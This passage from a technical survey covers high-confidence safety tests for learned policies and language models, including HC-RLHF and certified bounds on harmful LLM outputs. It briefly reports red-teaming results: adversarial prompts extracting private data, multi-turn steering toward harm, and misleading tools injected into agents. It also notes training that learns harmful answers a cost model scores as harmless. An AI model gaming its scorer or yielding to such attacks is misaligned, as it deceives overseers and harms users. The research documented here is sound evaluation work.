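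Deep networks can represent linear functions, so the result applies to them too. Assuming that a value network is flexible enough to represent the truth and that the log covers the features well is not enough for a useful general guarantee. A larger network makes the first assumption more plausible but adds no information about situations missing from the log. In experiments that Pavse and Hanna cite, evaluation still failed when the log was very different from what the target policy would do, even with features from the target policy's own value network, which are sufficient to represent its values. The same features worked well in Pavse and Hanna's own tests, where half of each log came from the target policy.

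The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't show that any particular robot is one. STITCH-OPE's results on 768-step runs show that useful estimates are possible on standard simulated robots. Guarantees are also possible under stronger assumptions. If the log covers every situation and action that the candidate reaches, with a bounded density ratio, and the value network can represent every regression target, the amount of data that FQE needs grows only polynomially with the horizon. The engineer can sometimes arrange good coverage by adding variety to the behaviour policy or by keeping the candidate close to it. The log provides no direct test of whether the network can represent every target, so that assumption is harder to establish.

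The theorem does not apply to fresh rollouts, because they visit the situations missing from the log. In the 20-step example, 150 rollouts would estimate a return between 0 and 1 to within 0.1 at δ = 0.05, whereas an estimate from the log would need about a trillion samples.

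## Dividing the data and handling a refusal

Every bound so far assumes that the engineer chose the candidate policy without looking at the data used to compute the bound. Testing the candidate on its own training data breaks this assumption, and the resulting error is worse for a flexible network.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 one-step rollouts, each from a different situation. The behaviour policy chose between two actions with equal probability, and each action returned 0 or 1 with equal probability, so every policy has an expected return of 0.5. A large network can memorise this log, repeating the logged action wherever the return was 1 and taking the other action wherever it was 0. The logged actions it repeats have an importance weight of 2 and the rest have a weight of 0, so the weighted returns average about 1. Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 values between 0 and 2 is 0.077, which gives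 a floor of 0.92 for a policy whose true value is 0.5. On 1,000 new rollouts, the same network's weighted returns would average about 0.5, and the floor would be a correct 0.42.

A rule with two or three weights can't memorise 1,000 situations, so reusing the log would inflate its floor much less. Network size therefore matters when searching for a candidate, but it doesn't affect a test on held-out data.

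### One test, many tests and cross-validation

Testing k policies at level δ can raise the chance of releasing a bad one to as much as kδ, depending on how closely the tests are related. If 20 policies all just miss the requirement and each is tested on its own fresh rollouts, the chance of at least one false pass can reach 64 per cent at δ = 0.05. If those policies are nearly identical and are tested on the same rollouts, they pass or fail together, so the chance stays near 5 per cent. The engineer usually can't tell how closely the tests are related, so a guarantee has to cover the worst case.

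Testing one policy against several requirements doesn't need this correction. Suppose the walker must achieve a minimum return and stay under a maximum energy use. The engineer tests each requirement at δ = 0.05 and releases the policy only if it passes both tests. A policy that breaks either requirement can be released only if it passes that requirement's test by luck, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time.

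A single held-out test avoids the problem but leaves less data for training. With 1,000 rollouts, holding out 800 gives a Hoeffding margin of 0.043 and holding out 500 gives 0.055. Moving 300 rollouts from the test to training is therefore worthwhile only if they improve the candidate by more than about 0.011. The best split depends on the policy, because a simple rule may not improve that much, while a deep network trained on 200 rollouts could easily gain more than that from another 300.

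The union bound allows k candidates to be tested by giving each a share δ/k of the permitted error δ. With Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of 0.05 takes 600 rollouts for one candidate, about 880 for four, 1,200 for 20 and 2,000 for 1,000. The number grows slowly, with the logarithm of k. The same logged rollouts can be used for every candidate, but fresh rollouts have to be run separately for each, so 20 candidates would need 1,200 runs each.

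Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025), in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, use the union bound to choose a policy for an agent that has to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. They start from a short list of ready-made policies, test each at δ divided by the length of the list, and return the one with the highest estimated return among those that pass. This suits an engineer who has a few trained networks and no reliable way of picking the best one beforehand. It doesn't suit the training process itself, because every setting of the weights that training could have reached counts as a candidate. (PAC-Bayes bounds, which use all the data for both training and certification, handle that case differently.)

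Cross-validation within the training data helps the engineer choose a better candidate without touching the held-out data. The engineer divides the training rollouts into groups, trains on all but one, scores the resulting policy on the group left out, and repeats this for each group. The average score shows which training settings work well. This average can't replace the safety test, because each score belongs to a slightly different policy and the final candidate is different again. The main drawback is computing time. With 20 groups, each setting requires 20 training runs, which are quick for a small linear rule but slow for a large network.

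### High Confidence Policy Improvement

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues used cross-validation within one fifth of the log and ran a single test on the other four fifths. They set the required performance to the existing policy's estimated performance and δ to 0.05.

To choose a candidate, they used the training rollouts to predict the floor that the test would give each policy with the larger number of held-out rollouts. Among the policies with a predicted floor above the requirement, they chose the one with the highest estimated return. If no policy qualified, they chose the one with the highest predicted floor.

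When data are scarce, this search tends to find policies that look excellent on the training part and then fail the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore tried limiting the search to mixtures of the old policy π₀ and a new policy π:

μ(a|s) = απ(a|s) + (1 − α)π₀(a|s).

With α = 0.5, if the old policy takes an action 40 per cent of the time, the new policy can take it between 20 and 70 per cent of the time. Cross-validation with up to 20 groups selects α. A small α prevents overfitting but also rules out large improvements.

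A mountain car experiment compared three ways of computing the floor from importance-weighted returns. The truncated empirical Bernstein bound is strict, while Student's t and a bootstrap with 2,000 resamples are approximate.

| Logged rollouts | Result on mountain car |
|---|---|
| 50 | The strict bound never changed the policy; the bootstrap could already support an improvement |
| 400 | The strict bound succeeded with cross-validation |
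| 900 | The strict bound succeeded without cross-validation |
| 5,000 | All three bounds led to an optimal policy |

The strict bound is unlikely to succeed with 50 rollouts, because only 40 of them reach the test. The last term of the empirical Bernstein bound subtracts more than 0.2 from the floor, even with the lowest cap that Thomas and colleagues allow, while the requirement was only about 0.2. With 900 rollouts, 720 reach the test and the same term is close to 0.01. The bootstrap result comes from a version of the algorithm that releases an improved policy, collects more rollouts with it and tries again, so it isn't exactly comparable to the other entries.

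In that incremental version, the share of policies wrongly declared safe stayed below 0.6 per cent on mountain car, against an allowed 5 per cent. There were no errors on a small grid game or a web-advertising simulator, though the advertising results come from only ten trials per method. The low error rate is encouraging because the incremental version reuses test data from earlier rounds, which weakens the strict guarantee. But an error can occur only when the search proposes a bad candidate, and because the old mountain car policy was mediocre, a reasonable search would often have found a better one. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks where most candidates are worse than the policy they would replace.

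The policies in all three tasks were linear, not deep. Each computed its action probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features, and an evolutionary search adjusted the weights. The safety test would work the same way for a deep network, but the 180 training rollouts that were enough on mountain car might not produce a deep policy worth testing.

### How often a good policy fails the test

A refusal can mean that the policy is bad or that the test had too little data to certify a good one. The engineer can calculate the risk of the second case before collecting any data.

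Suppose the walker's true expected return is 0.05 above the requirement, and its returns have a standard deviation of 0.2. The policy passes if its average return exceeds the requirement by at least the margin of the bound. In one batch out of ten, the average of n fresh rollouts is more than 1.28 × 0.2/√n below the true value. To pass nine times in ten, the policy therefore needs

0.05 ≥ (margin of the bound) + 0.26/√n.

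At δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is 1.22/√n, so n has to be about 880. The t bound's margin is about 0.33/√n, so about 140 rollouts are enough.

| True margin above the requirement | Student's t | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 | 200 | 220 |
| 0.05 | 140 | 550 | 880 |
| 0.02 | 860 | 2,400 | 5,500 |

*Approximate number of fresh rollouts for a policy to pass nine times in ten, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and δ = 0.05.*

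With 140 rollouts, a policy that passes the t test nine times in ten would pass Hoeffding's test on the same data less than once in a thousand attempts, only because the bound is different.

Logged data raise these numbers further. By the earlier rule, n logged rollouts are equivalent to about n/M fresh ones, so matching 140 fresh rollouts takes about 170 logged ones for one joint over 20 steps and about three million for one joint over 1,000 steps. For the walker, an importance-weighted test would almost always refuse a good policy.

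### Refusal rates in published experiments

Several later papers report how often a Seldonian algorithm returned a policy or classifier at different data sizes.

| Study and task | What the algorithm could return | Amount of data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues (2017), insulin dosing | Dosing rule | 3–6 months of daily records | Safe improvements found |
| Weber and colleagues, employment prediction | Classifier | Under 1,000 examples | Always refused |
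| Weber and colleagues, employment prediction | Classifier | 4,096 examples | Returned one in 91% of trials |
| Zorzi and colleagues, chain game | Hand-written policies | 20 episodes | Returned one in about 25% of trials |
| Zorzi and colleagues, two-player blackjack | Deep policies with added randomness | 5,000 episodes | First reliable policies returned |
| Zorzi and colleagues, foraging game | Deep policies with added randomness | 10,000 episodes | Returned one in about 75% of trials |

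*The results for Zorzi and colleagues use the t bound.*

The insulin experiment used a metabolic simulator and counted each day as one rollout. In 200 trials, the algorithm of Thomas and colleagues never changed the treatment in a way that increased dangerously low blood sugar. A similar algorithm without a safety test often did.

In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to predict whether young people leaving foster care would find a job, while requiring that its predictions not harm the later wellbeing of either of two racial groups. The records were real, but the later effects were synthetic, which let the researchers control how strongly predictions affected wellbeing. With the same amount of data, the algorithm refused more often when the effect was weaker, because a small true margin is harder to tell from noise. The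 researchers also proved that, under mild assumptions, the probability of returning a fair classifier approaches 1 as the data grow without limit, as long as some fair classifier is not exactly on the boundary of the fairness constraint. Because this result only describes the limit, it doesn't give a refusal rate for any particular amount of data.

Zorzi and colleagues showed in blackjack and foraging that refusal rates for deep policies can be measured. They took snapshots of networks during training with PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, and made the actions partly random. In blackjack they set the requirement so that only one of the four candidates met it. Their estimator combined importance weights with a model of the game and the teammates. With per-decision importance weights alone, the algorithm refused in every blackjack trial, even with 10,000 episodes. With very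 little data, the t bound occasionally accepted a bad blackjack policy, but the empirical Bernstein bound did not.

But these games are small. Blackjack has 8,192 combinations of situation and action, and its episodes last at most 10 steps. The foraging game has about 31,000 combinations and episodes of at most 25 steps. Zorzi and colleagues could calculate the predicted values exactly from an estimated table of transitions. They got poor results when they used neural networks for this calculation instead. They also limited the estimates to a plausible range, which lowers the variance but can introduce a bias that the bounds don't account for.

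More data don't always reduce refusals. In *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022) presented Shifty, an algorithm for cases where the population changes between training and use. A replication confirmed that Shifty never returned an unfair model, but didn't find enough evidence that larger training sets stop it from refusing to return a model.

There appear to be no published refusal rates for deep policies with continuous actions and long runs, such as the walker's. The calculations above give an idea of what to expect, but they don't include the chance that training produces a poor candidate. Measuring the rates would mean repeating the whole procedure many times, including training, and few laboratories have the resources to do that with large networks.

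### More data, the old policy or a weaker bound

After a refusal, the simplest response is to collect more data and try again. The engineer can add the old test rollouts to the training part, since their result is now known, and test on new ones. Using δ = 0.025 for each of two attempts keeps the total error at 5 per cent. In the example with a true margin of 0.05, this raises the number of rollouts in a t test from about 140 to 170 per attempt. The engineer has to plan this before the first test, because a first attempt at δ = 0.05 would use the whole 5 per cent.

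Another option is to keep the old policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* leaves the decision after a refusal to the practitioner, who may go back to the original language model. This is reasonable when the new policy is only required to do no worse than the current one. But if the walker must reach 0.6 and its current controller reaches only 0.5, the old policy is inadequate too, and the engineer may have to take the robot out of service or use a slower, safer mode.

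Keeping an adequate old policy also has a downside that the formal guarantee doesn't measure. Refusing a policy that is 0.05 better gives up that improvement on every later run, which may mean lost clicks for a website or months on a worse dose for a patient.

Accepting an approximate bound can turn a refusal into a pass without new data, as the mountain car results suggest. But an engineer who switches from Hoeffding's inequality to the t bound after a refusal has in effect used the t bound all along. The certificate should name the t bound and its normality assumption, and nobody should describe it as almost a strict guarantee.

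### Changing less of the old policy

With logged data, a smaller change makes the test easier to pass because it keeps the importance weights near 1. Consider a 20-step task in which the old policy chooses evenly between two actions and the new one always takes the first. A mixture with proportion α of the new policy multiplies the second moment M by 1 + α² at each step. The improvement also shrinks, and if it is proportional to α, the number of logged rollouts needed is roughly proportional to

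(1 + α²)²⁰ / α².

This factor is about one million for the complete change, 350 for α = 0.5 and 53 for the best value, α = 0.23. At α = 0.1 it rises to 122 because the improvement becomes too small to detect. An engineer with limited data therefore does best to move about a quarter of the way, release that policy if it passes, collect rollouts from it and repeat. Thomas and colleagues' incremental results fit this reasoning. With 200 rollouts in total, repeated small releases reached average returns of 0.7 to 0.86 on mountain car under the approximate bounds, compared with about 0.6 for a single attempt.

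Other methods change the policy completely in some situations and leave it alone elsewhere. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), introduced by Laroche and colleagues in 2019, counts how often the log contains each action in each situation. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. The algorithm can change the probabilities of the other actions to improve on the old policy.

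SPIBB needs the old policy's action probabilities, which a record of doctors' decisions doesn't contain. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, found that SPIBB's worst results on a grid game became considerably worse when they had to estimate the old policy. Their method, DPRL, recommends an action only if the log contains at least N examples of it in that situation and their average outcome is at least as good as the situation's overall average. If no action qualifies, DPRL hands control back to whoever or whatever made the original decisions, so it doesn't need to estimate the old policy. For continuous readings, it counts examples within a chosen distance instead of exact matches.

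With N = 50, DPRL deferred to the doctors more than 95 per cent of the time on intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, so a clinician could review the few remaining recommendations. DPRL was also the only method tested with a higher estimated value than the doctors, but that estimate came from off-policy evaluation and was not a certified lower bound.

Sharma and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse than the old policy the new one can be. In the version for exact situations, with probability at least 1 − δ,

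J(new) − J(old) ≥ −(V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( ln(C/δ) / N ),

where V_max is the largest possible value, γ is the discount and C is the number of situation–action pairs with at least N examples. The bound doesn't grow with the number of situations that the log rarely visits, an advantage over earlier results. It is still very loose. With γ = 0.99, N = 50, C = 100 and δ = 0.05, it allows a loss of 39 times the largest possible value. Reducing the permitted loss to a tenth of that value would take about 7.6 million examples of every pair. The right-hand side is also always negative, so even a tight version would limit the damage without certifying an improvement.

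The rule may still be useful for choosing a candidate for a separate safety test. If the walker's new policy differs from the old one in only 5 per cent of its steps, again by 0.1 standard deviations in each torque, M falls from 10²⁶ to about 20, and a log of several thousand rollouts becomes informative. DPRL makes sharper changes because it always takes the recommended action. If the old policy took that action half the time, each such step doubles M, which is manageable for ten steps but not for 50. DPRL also requires neighbours that are truly similar, which is hard to ensure for camera images or long texts.

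### Blending with a safe policy

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, replace the choice between release and refusal with a scale. At one end is a policy π₀ that is already known to be safe enough, and at the other is the new policy π. The blended policy is

π_β(a|s) ∝ min( π(a|s), β · π₀(a|s) ),

which means that no action can have more than β times its probability under the safe policy, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the safe policy chooses between a cautious and a bold action with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, while the new policy uses 0.1 and 0.9. At β = 4.5 or above, the blend is the new policy. At β = 0.5 the two actions are equally likely, and at β = 0.125 or below the blend is the safe policy.

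The method chooses β with data recorded under the safe policy. It starts at the safe end and increases β in small steps, using importance weights at each step to estimate how often the blended policy would cause a violation. To this estimate it adds an allowance for the next, unseen case, which it assumes has the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss. The search stops before the resulting estimate first exceeds the user's limit. If the bold action causes a violation 40 per cent of the time and the cautious one never does, a limit of 20 per cent leads to β = 0.5 when data are plentiful. When data are scarce, the allowance is larger and β is lower, so the operator gets a more cautious policy instead of a refusal.

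For actions built from many parts, such as sentences, the rescaling factor takes too long to compute. Rejection sampling can still draw actions from the blend without it. The computer draws a proposal from one of the two policies, accepts it with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for it, and draws again after each rejection. This requires no retraining but takes more computing time per action.

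Prinster and colleagues bound the average rate of violations over both the random calibration data and the next action. Unlike the certificates discussed so far, this guarantee doesn't bound the probability that a particular blended policy exceeds the limit. Suppose a method produced a policy with no violations from half of all data sets and a policy with a 20 per cent violation rate from the other half. It would satisfy an average limit of 10 per cent, even though half of its policies had twice that rate. An engineer can use Markov's inequality to convert the average into a statement with confidence 1 − δ, but this requires a much lower average limit. To guarantee a violation rate of at most 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the average limit must be 0.25 per cent.

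The theorem also adds to the limit a term that depends on how much β changes when one calibration example changes. The exact weights require too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them, and the proof does not cover the approximation. The safe policy must already satisfy the limit, which has to be shown by other means.

In one of their experiments, a deep network with a language-model architecture and 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols for a synthetic problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. Some sequences were infeasible, and without control their share of the proposals rose above 80 per cent as training continued. The blend kept the share near the chosen limit. Limits above 60 per cent led to slightly better sequences, probably because fewer trials were wasted. The experiment shows that the method can work with a real network and a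 long product of probabilities, but it is less informative about safety problems in which a violation rate of even 1 per cent would be too high.

Other researchers also rely on a known fallback or a restricted set of changes, but certify something other than the average return. Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2025), in *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees*, switch between a high-performing policy and a fallback known to reach its goal, and prove that the combination also reaches it. *SafeAdapt* (2026) keeps updates to a deep policy inside a region where it remains safe in a set of critical situations. Both approaches need information that a log of returns doesn't contain, either a proof that the fallback reaches its goal or a description of the safe actions.

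### Interpreting frequent refusals

Frequent refusals may show that the safeguard is working. In the chain game of Zorzi and colleagues, choosing the policy with the best estimated return, without a safety test, led to an unreliable policy in 10 to 25 per cent of trials. The algorithm with the test never returned an unreliable policy, but it often returned no policy. In the experiments of Weber and colleagues, three standard methods returned a classifier every time, but none of the classifiers met both fairness requirements.

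The less favourable interpretation of a refusal is that the method can't solve the problem. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that the high-probability guarantee and optimization method of RobinHood, a Seldonian algorithm for one-step decisions, make it hard to scale to large, high-dimensional data and may severely compromise its performance. An algorithm that always refuses still counts as Seldonian, so a record of zero errors isn't evidence that a method is useful.

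The engineer can often tell which interpretation applies by calculating how likely a good policy was to pass. Suppose half of all candidates exceed the requirement by 0.05 and the other half only just miss it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 as before. A t test with 140 rollouts refuses about 10 per cent of the good candidates and 95 per cent of the bad ones, so after a refusal the chance that the candidate was good is about 10 per cent. The engineer should then look for a better policy. Hoeffding's test with the same 140 rollouts refuses nearly every candidate, good or bad, so a refusal leaves the chance at about 50 per cent. The engineer then needs more data or a tighter bound before drawing any conclusion about the network.

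## A full run on language models

Training a candidate on one part of the data and testing it once on the rest also works for networks far larger than the walker's. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues applied this procedure to three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains a model to give helpful answers and releases it only if its answers to held-out prompts pass a test for harm. A rollout here has a single step, in which the prompt is the situation and the complete answer is the action.

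### Reward, cost and the constraint

Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns one from comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the more helpful one. A network called the reward model then learns a score r(x, y) for each prompt x and answer y, so that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))).

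If two scores differ by 2, for example, people should prefer the higher-scoring answer 88 per cent of the time. A second network, the cost model C, learns in the same way from judgements about which answer is more harmful. HC-RLHF takes this separation from an earlier method, Safe RLHF. The model must be as helpful as possible while its mean cost stays below a threshold:

E[C(x, y)] ≤ τ.

The average is over prompts from a fixed distribution and the model's own answers. A lower τ is stricter.

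The comparisons determine only the difference in cost between two answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every cost, or a different constant for each prompt, leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Safe RLHF uses extra training terms that push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. HC-RLHF leaves these terms out, so a cost of zero need not separate harmless answers from harmful ones, and a threshold of −12 is meaningful only for this cost model.

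### Training against a pessimistic cost

A candidate that only just meets the constraint on the training prompts may have done so by luck. HC-RLHF therefore trains against a stricter condition:

mean cost + K × (standard deviation of the cost) ≤ τ.

K is four times the t margin for one training batch plus twice the t margin for the later test. At δ = 0.1, with 128 answers per step across four GPUs, K is about 0.5, or about 1 if "batch" means only the 32 answers on one GPU. With 4,000 prompts, the test's margin is only 0.02 standard deviations, so a candidate that meets its training target should pass easily.

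Training enforces the condition with a penalty whose weight rises while the left-hand side is above τ and falls while it is below. Another penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The standard deviation in the condition adds an extra penalty for unusual answers, even unusually harmless ones. At K = 0.5, lowering an answer's cost increases the total penalty once that cost is more than two standard deviations below the mean.

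### Testing the candidate's own answers

The safety test computes a t upper bound on the mean cost over the held-out prompts and releases the candidate if the bound is at most τ. The prompts can come from a log, because in a single exchange the model has no influence on what the user asks, but the candidate has to generate the answers. Generating 4,000 answers takes only computing time, and each is a fresh rollout that needs no importance weight. In the earlier example with 100 real choices per answer, 4,000 logged answers from another model would have been equivalent to about 80 fresh ones.

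The published algorithm is ambiguous about whether to score recorded answers or new ones generated by each candidate. It loops over pairs of prompts and answers in the held-out data, which could mean recorded answers, but scoring those would give every candidate the same result. Elsewhere, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues describe the data as prompts and define the constraint over the candidate's own answers, so they probably generated new ones. The algorithm also compares the bound on the cost with zero instead of τ, which is correct only when τ = 0.

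### Results at five thresholds

For the LLaMA3.2-3B model, the researchers used 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 test prompts, and tried thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. They then measured each model's mean cost on a large separate data set. HC-RLHF met all five thresholds, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

They ran only one trial per threshold and acknowledge that this is too few to estimate a failure rate. The different training targets may explain the result. Safe RLHF aims for a mean cost of τ, so it can easily end up slightly above it, while HC-RLHF aims for at least half a standard deviation below τ. Safe RLHF might do just as well with a lower target, but without a held-out test its user would have no guarantee of that.

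Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, also compared answers to 100 new prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties. If the two models were equally harmless, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6 per cent of the time. This is modest evidence that answers with a lower learned cost are also less harmful according to a different judge.

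### Zero failures in 30 trials

For the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, the researchers repeated the procedure 30 times at δ = 0.1, using resampled data sets of 1,000 examples. Every candidate passed the safety test and met the constraint on a large held-out data set.

If the trials were independent, zero failures in 30 would put the failure rate below

1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5 per cent

with 95 per cent confidence. That is barely under the permitted 10 per cent, and 28 trials would not have been enough. An algorithm that failed 10 per cent of the time would still have about a 4 per cent chance of 30 trials without a failure. Resampling also means that the trials reused data, so they were not fully independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker than the calculation suggests.

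The absence of refusals matters more, because every candidate was safe and the algorithm would have had the same perfect record without a safety test. The trials are therefore evidence that the pessimistic training works, but they provide little evidence about whether the test catches bad candidates. A better check would be to run the test many times, with new prompts, on a model whose mean cost is slightly above τ, which requires no retraining.

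### Normality and fixed prompts

The t bound's normality assumption is reasonable for 4,000 prompts unless a few extreme costs dominate. The paper offers Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative. Its margin at δ = 0.1 with 4,000 prompts is 1.7 per cent of the range of possible costs.

Suppose costs lie between −20 and 20 with a standard deviation of 5. Hoeffding's margin is then 0.68, compared with 0.10 for the t bound. A candidate that met its training target would have a mean cost about 2.5 below τ and would pass either test, so using the stricter guarantee would not change the result. However, Hoeffding's bound requires a known range, and a cost model's output has no natural limits. Raising very low costs to −20 keeps the upper bound valid, but cutting high costs to 20 hides how severe the worst answers are.

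The guarantee also assumes that users keep sending the same mix of prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues warn that harmful requests may become more common and that people may rephrase them to avoid detection. The guarantee does not cover long conversations either. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), open models gave safe responses 85 to 100 per cent of the time on the first turn, but these rates did not reliably predict how the models behaved later in the conversation.

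### A low average can hide severe answers

Many harmless answers can outweigh a few terrible ones in the mean cost. Suppose 99 per cent of a model's answers have a cost of −13 and 1 per cent have a cost of 50. The mean is −12.4, so the model would almost always pass at the strictest threshold. In the published comparisons, 1 to 3 per cent of the HC-RLHF models' answers had a cost above zero.

The same test answers could support a certificate on the share of harmful answers. If the cost model marked 40 of the 4,000 as harmful, the Clopper–Pearson ceiling would be 1.2 per cent at δ = 0.1. Even if it marked none, the ceiling would be 0.058 per cent, or about 575 harmful answers in a million.

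*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) criticizes constraints on mean cost, including the one in HC-RLHF, because they can miss rare catastrophes. Its training method, RAD, sorts the new and original models' costs separately from lowest to highest and compares them rank by rank. Users can give the highest costs extra weight. In its basic form, however, the constraint adds up the improvements and ignores ranks where the new model is worse, so large gains on ordinary answers can satisfy it even if the worst answers deteriorate.

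Another option is to limit the average cost of the worst 1 per cent of answers. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this measure, called conditional value-at-risk, for rewards. In the example above, this average would be 50. Only 40 of 4,000 test answers fall in the worst 1 per cent, so a tight bound on their average cost needs far more prompts than a bound on the mean over all answers.

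### A learned cost is not the same as harm

HC-RLHF uses the same cost model for training and testing. If the candidate learns during training to write harmful answers that the cost model scores as harmless, the test will not detect them. The paper describes this problem for reward models, where scores can keep rising while the answers get worse.

Human labels can correct for a judge's mistakes. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, estimate two error rates from a small human-labelled sample and use them to adjust a test on a much larger sample that an automatic judge has labelled. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent harmful answers, and the judge flags 80 per cent of harmful answers and 2 per cent of harmless ones. A model exactly at the limit would have

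0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 5.9 per cent

of its answers flagged. The test then subtracts a margin for sampling error and for uncertainty about the judge.

This margin lowers the pass mark to about 4.6 per cent of answers flagged, given 4,000 judged answers, 500 human labels (25 of them for harmful answers) and a permitted error of 5 per cent. That corresponds to a true rate of 3.3 per cent. Unlimited judged answers would raise this true rate only to 3.5 per cent, because the uncertainty about the judge would remain. A test on the 500 human labels alone would pass a model at 3.4 per cent, so this fairly good judge adds almost nothing. At a limit of 1 per cent, the judge's false alarms would make the combined test worse than the human labels alone.

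Feng and colleagues tried their test on answers from the language model Alpaca-7B, using judge models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The test kept wrongful passes near the permitted rate and outperformed direct testing when the judge was reliable. It relies on a normal approximation, which they warn may be inaccurate for rare failures. The human-labelled answers should come from the candidate model, since training may have changed how often the judge is wrong.

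*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) also starts from human preferences. Its algorithm, POSTPI, gives high-confidence performance guarantees without direct knowledge of the true reward.

### Certificates for conversations and agents

Other researchers certify existing models without training them. They sample prompts from a stated distribution, judge the responses and compute a confidence bound, usually Clopper–Pearson. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for defining such distributions. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) samples whole conversations from a network of related questions and counts a conversation as harmful if any answer in it is harmful. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) tests agents that choose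 a software tool for a user's request while another model adds misleading tools to the list.

| Study | System | Conditions | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Qwen-3 (4B) | Adversarial prompts | Reveals private email information at least 24% of the time |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Qwen-VL | Driving scenes with right turns in rain | Responds safely at most 10% of the time |
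| Wang and colleagues | Worst of several 2025 frontier models | Conversations that steer towards a harmful goal | Gives a harmful answer in up to 70% of conversations or more |
| Yeon and colleagues | Agents using models of 4 to 14 billion parameters | Ten rounds of misleading tools | Chooses suitable tools throughout at most about 20% of the time |

*For Wang and colleagues, 70 per cent is the highest of the certified lower bounds.*

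These bounds certify that a system is unreliable under difficult conditions. They don't give its failure rate with ordinary users, who would ask different questions.

Each test of the agents used 1,000 trials. With the original tools, the agents chose correctly 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Part of the fall to 20 per cent could come from requiring ten correct choices in a row, but the bound was still 75 per cent after ten rounds with a milder kind of misleading tool, so the harsher tools must account for much of the drop. The automatic judge agreed with people on 93 per cent of 200 audited outcomes, and correcting the wrongly accepted choices changed the two lowest bounds by at most 0.05.

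Sampling whole conversations also avoids multiplying a separate bound for each turn, because a 20-turn conversation counts as one rollout. If every turn is safe with probability at least 0.95, multiplying the bounds guarantees only a 36 per cent chance that all 20 turns are safe. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) obtains a bound about twice as high by grouping similar states of the conversation. When whole conversations are sampled, each question can depend on the model's last answer, as long as each conversation starts afresh.

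*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies the judge itself, a language model that detects attacks. It uses one set of data to write candidate instructions for the judge, another to bound the share of attacks the judge misses, and a third to evaluate the chosen instructions.

### Finding rare harmful answers

One answer per prompt is enough to estimate an average, but it gives little information about the risk of any particular prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered 1.6 per cent of them harmfully when it always used the most likely next token. When it generated 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

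They reduced the number of samples needed by using importance weights, which help here because the researchers can choose the behaviour policy. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweighted those answers to match the original model. To keep the weights manageable, they could mix the altered model with the original or use it only for the first few tokens. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000, but the estimates have no guaranteed upper bound. The researchers also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

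*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes bounds on the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling produced no harmful answers and gave upper bounds between 0.038 and 0.284. The highest bounds correspond to only about 11 complete answers.

Their own method searches for likely harmful answers and adds up the probabilities the model assigns to them. If the judge is correct, the sum is a lower bound on the probability of harm that holds with certainty. For one request to Llama 3.2 3B, the bound was about four in ten million, where sampling had given zero. A lower bound can prove that a model sometimes gives harmful answers, but not that they are rare.

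Upper bounds on very small probabilities require especially large amounts of computation when every prompt needs its own bound. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used a million samples for each of 50 harmful prompts to certify a defence against altered wording. This took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs, and each 99 per cent guarantee covers one prompt, not all 50 together.

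## Bounds that cover many networks at once

A held-out test takes rollouts away from training. With a PAC-Bayes bound, an engineer can train and certify on the same rollouts, but the margin widens with the distance that training moved the network. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a common name for guarantees that hold with probability at least 1 − δ.)

### The price of choosing afterwards

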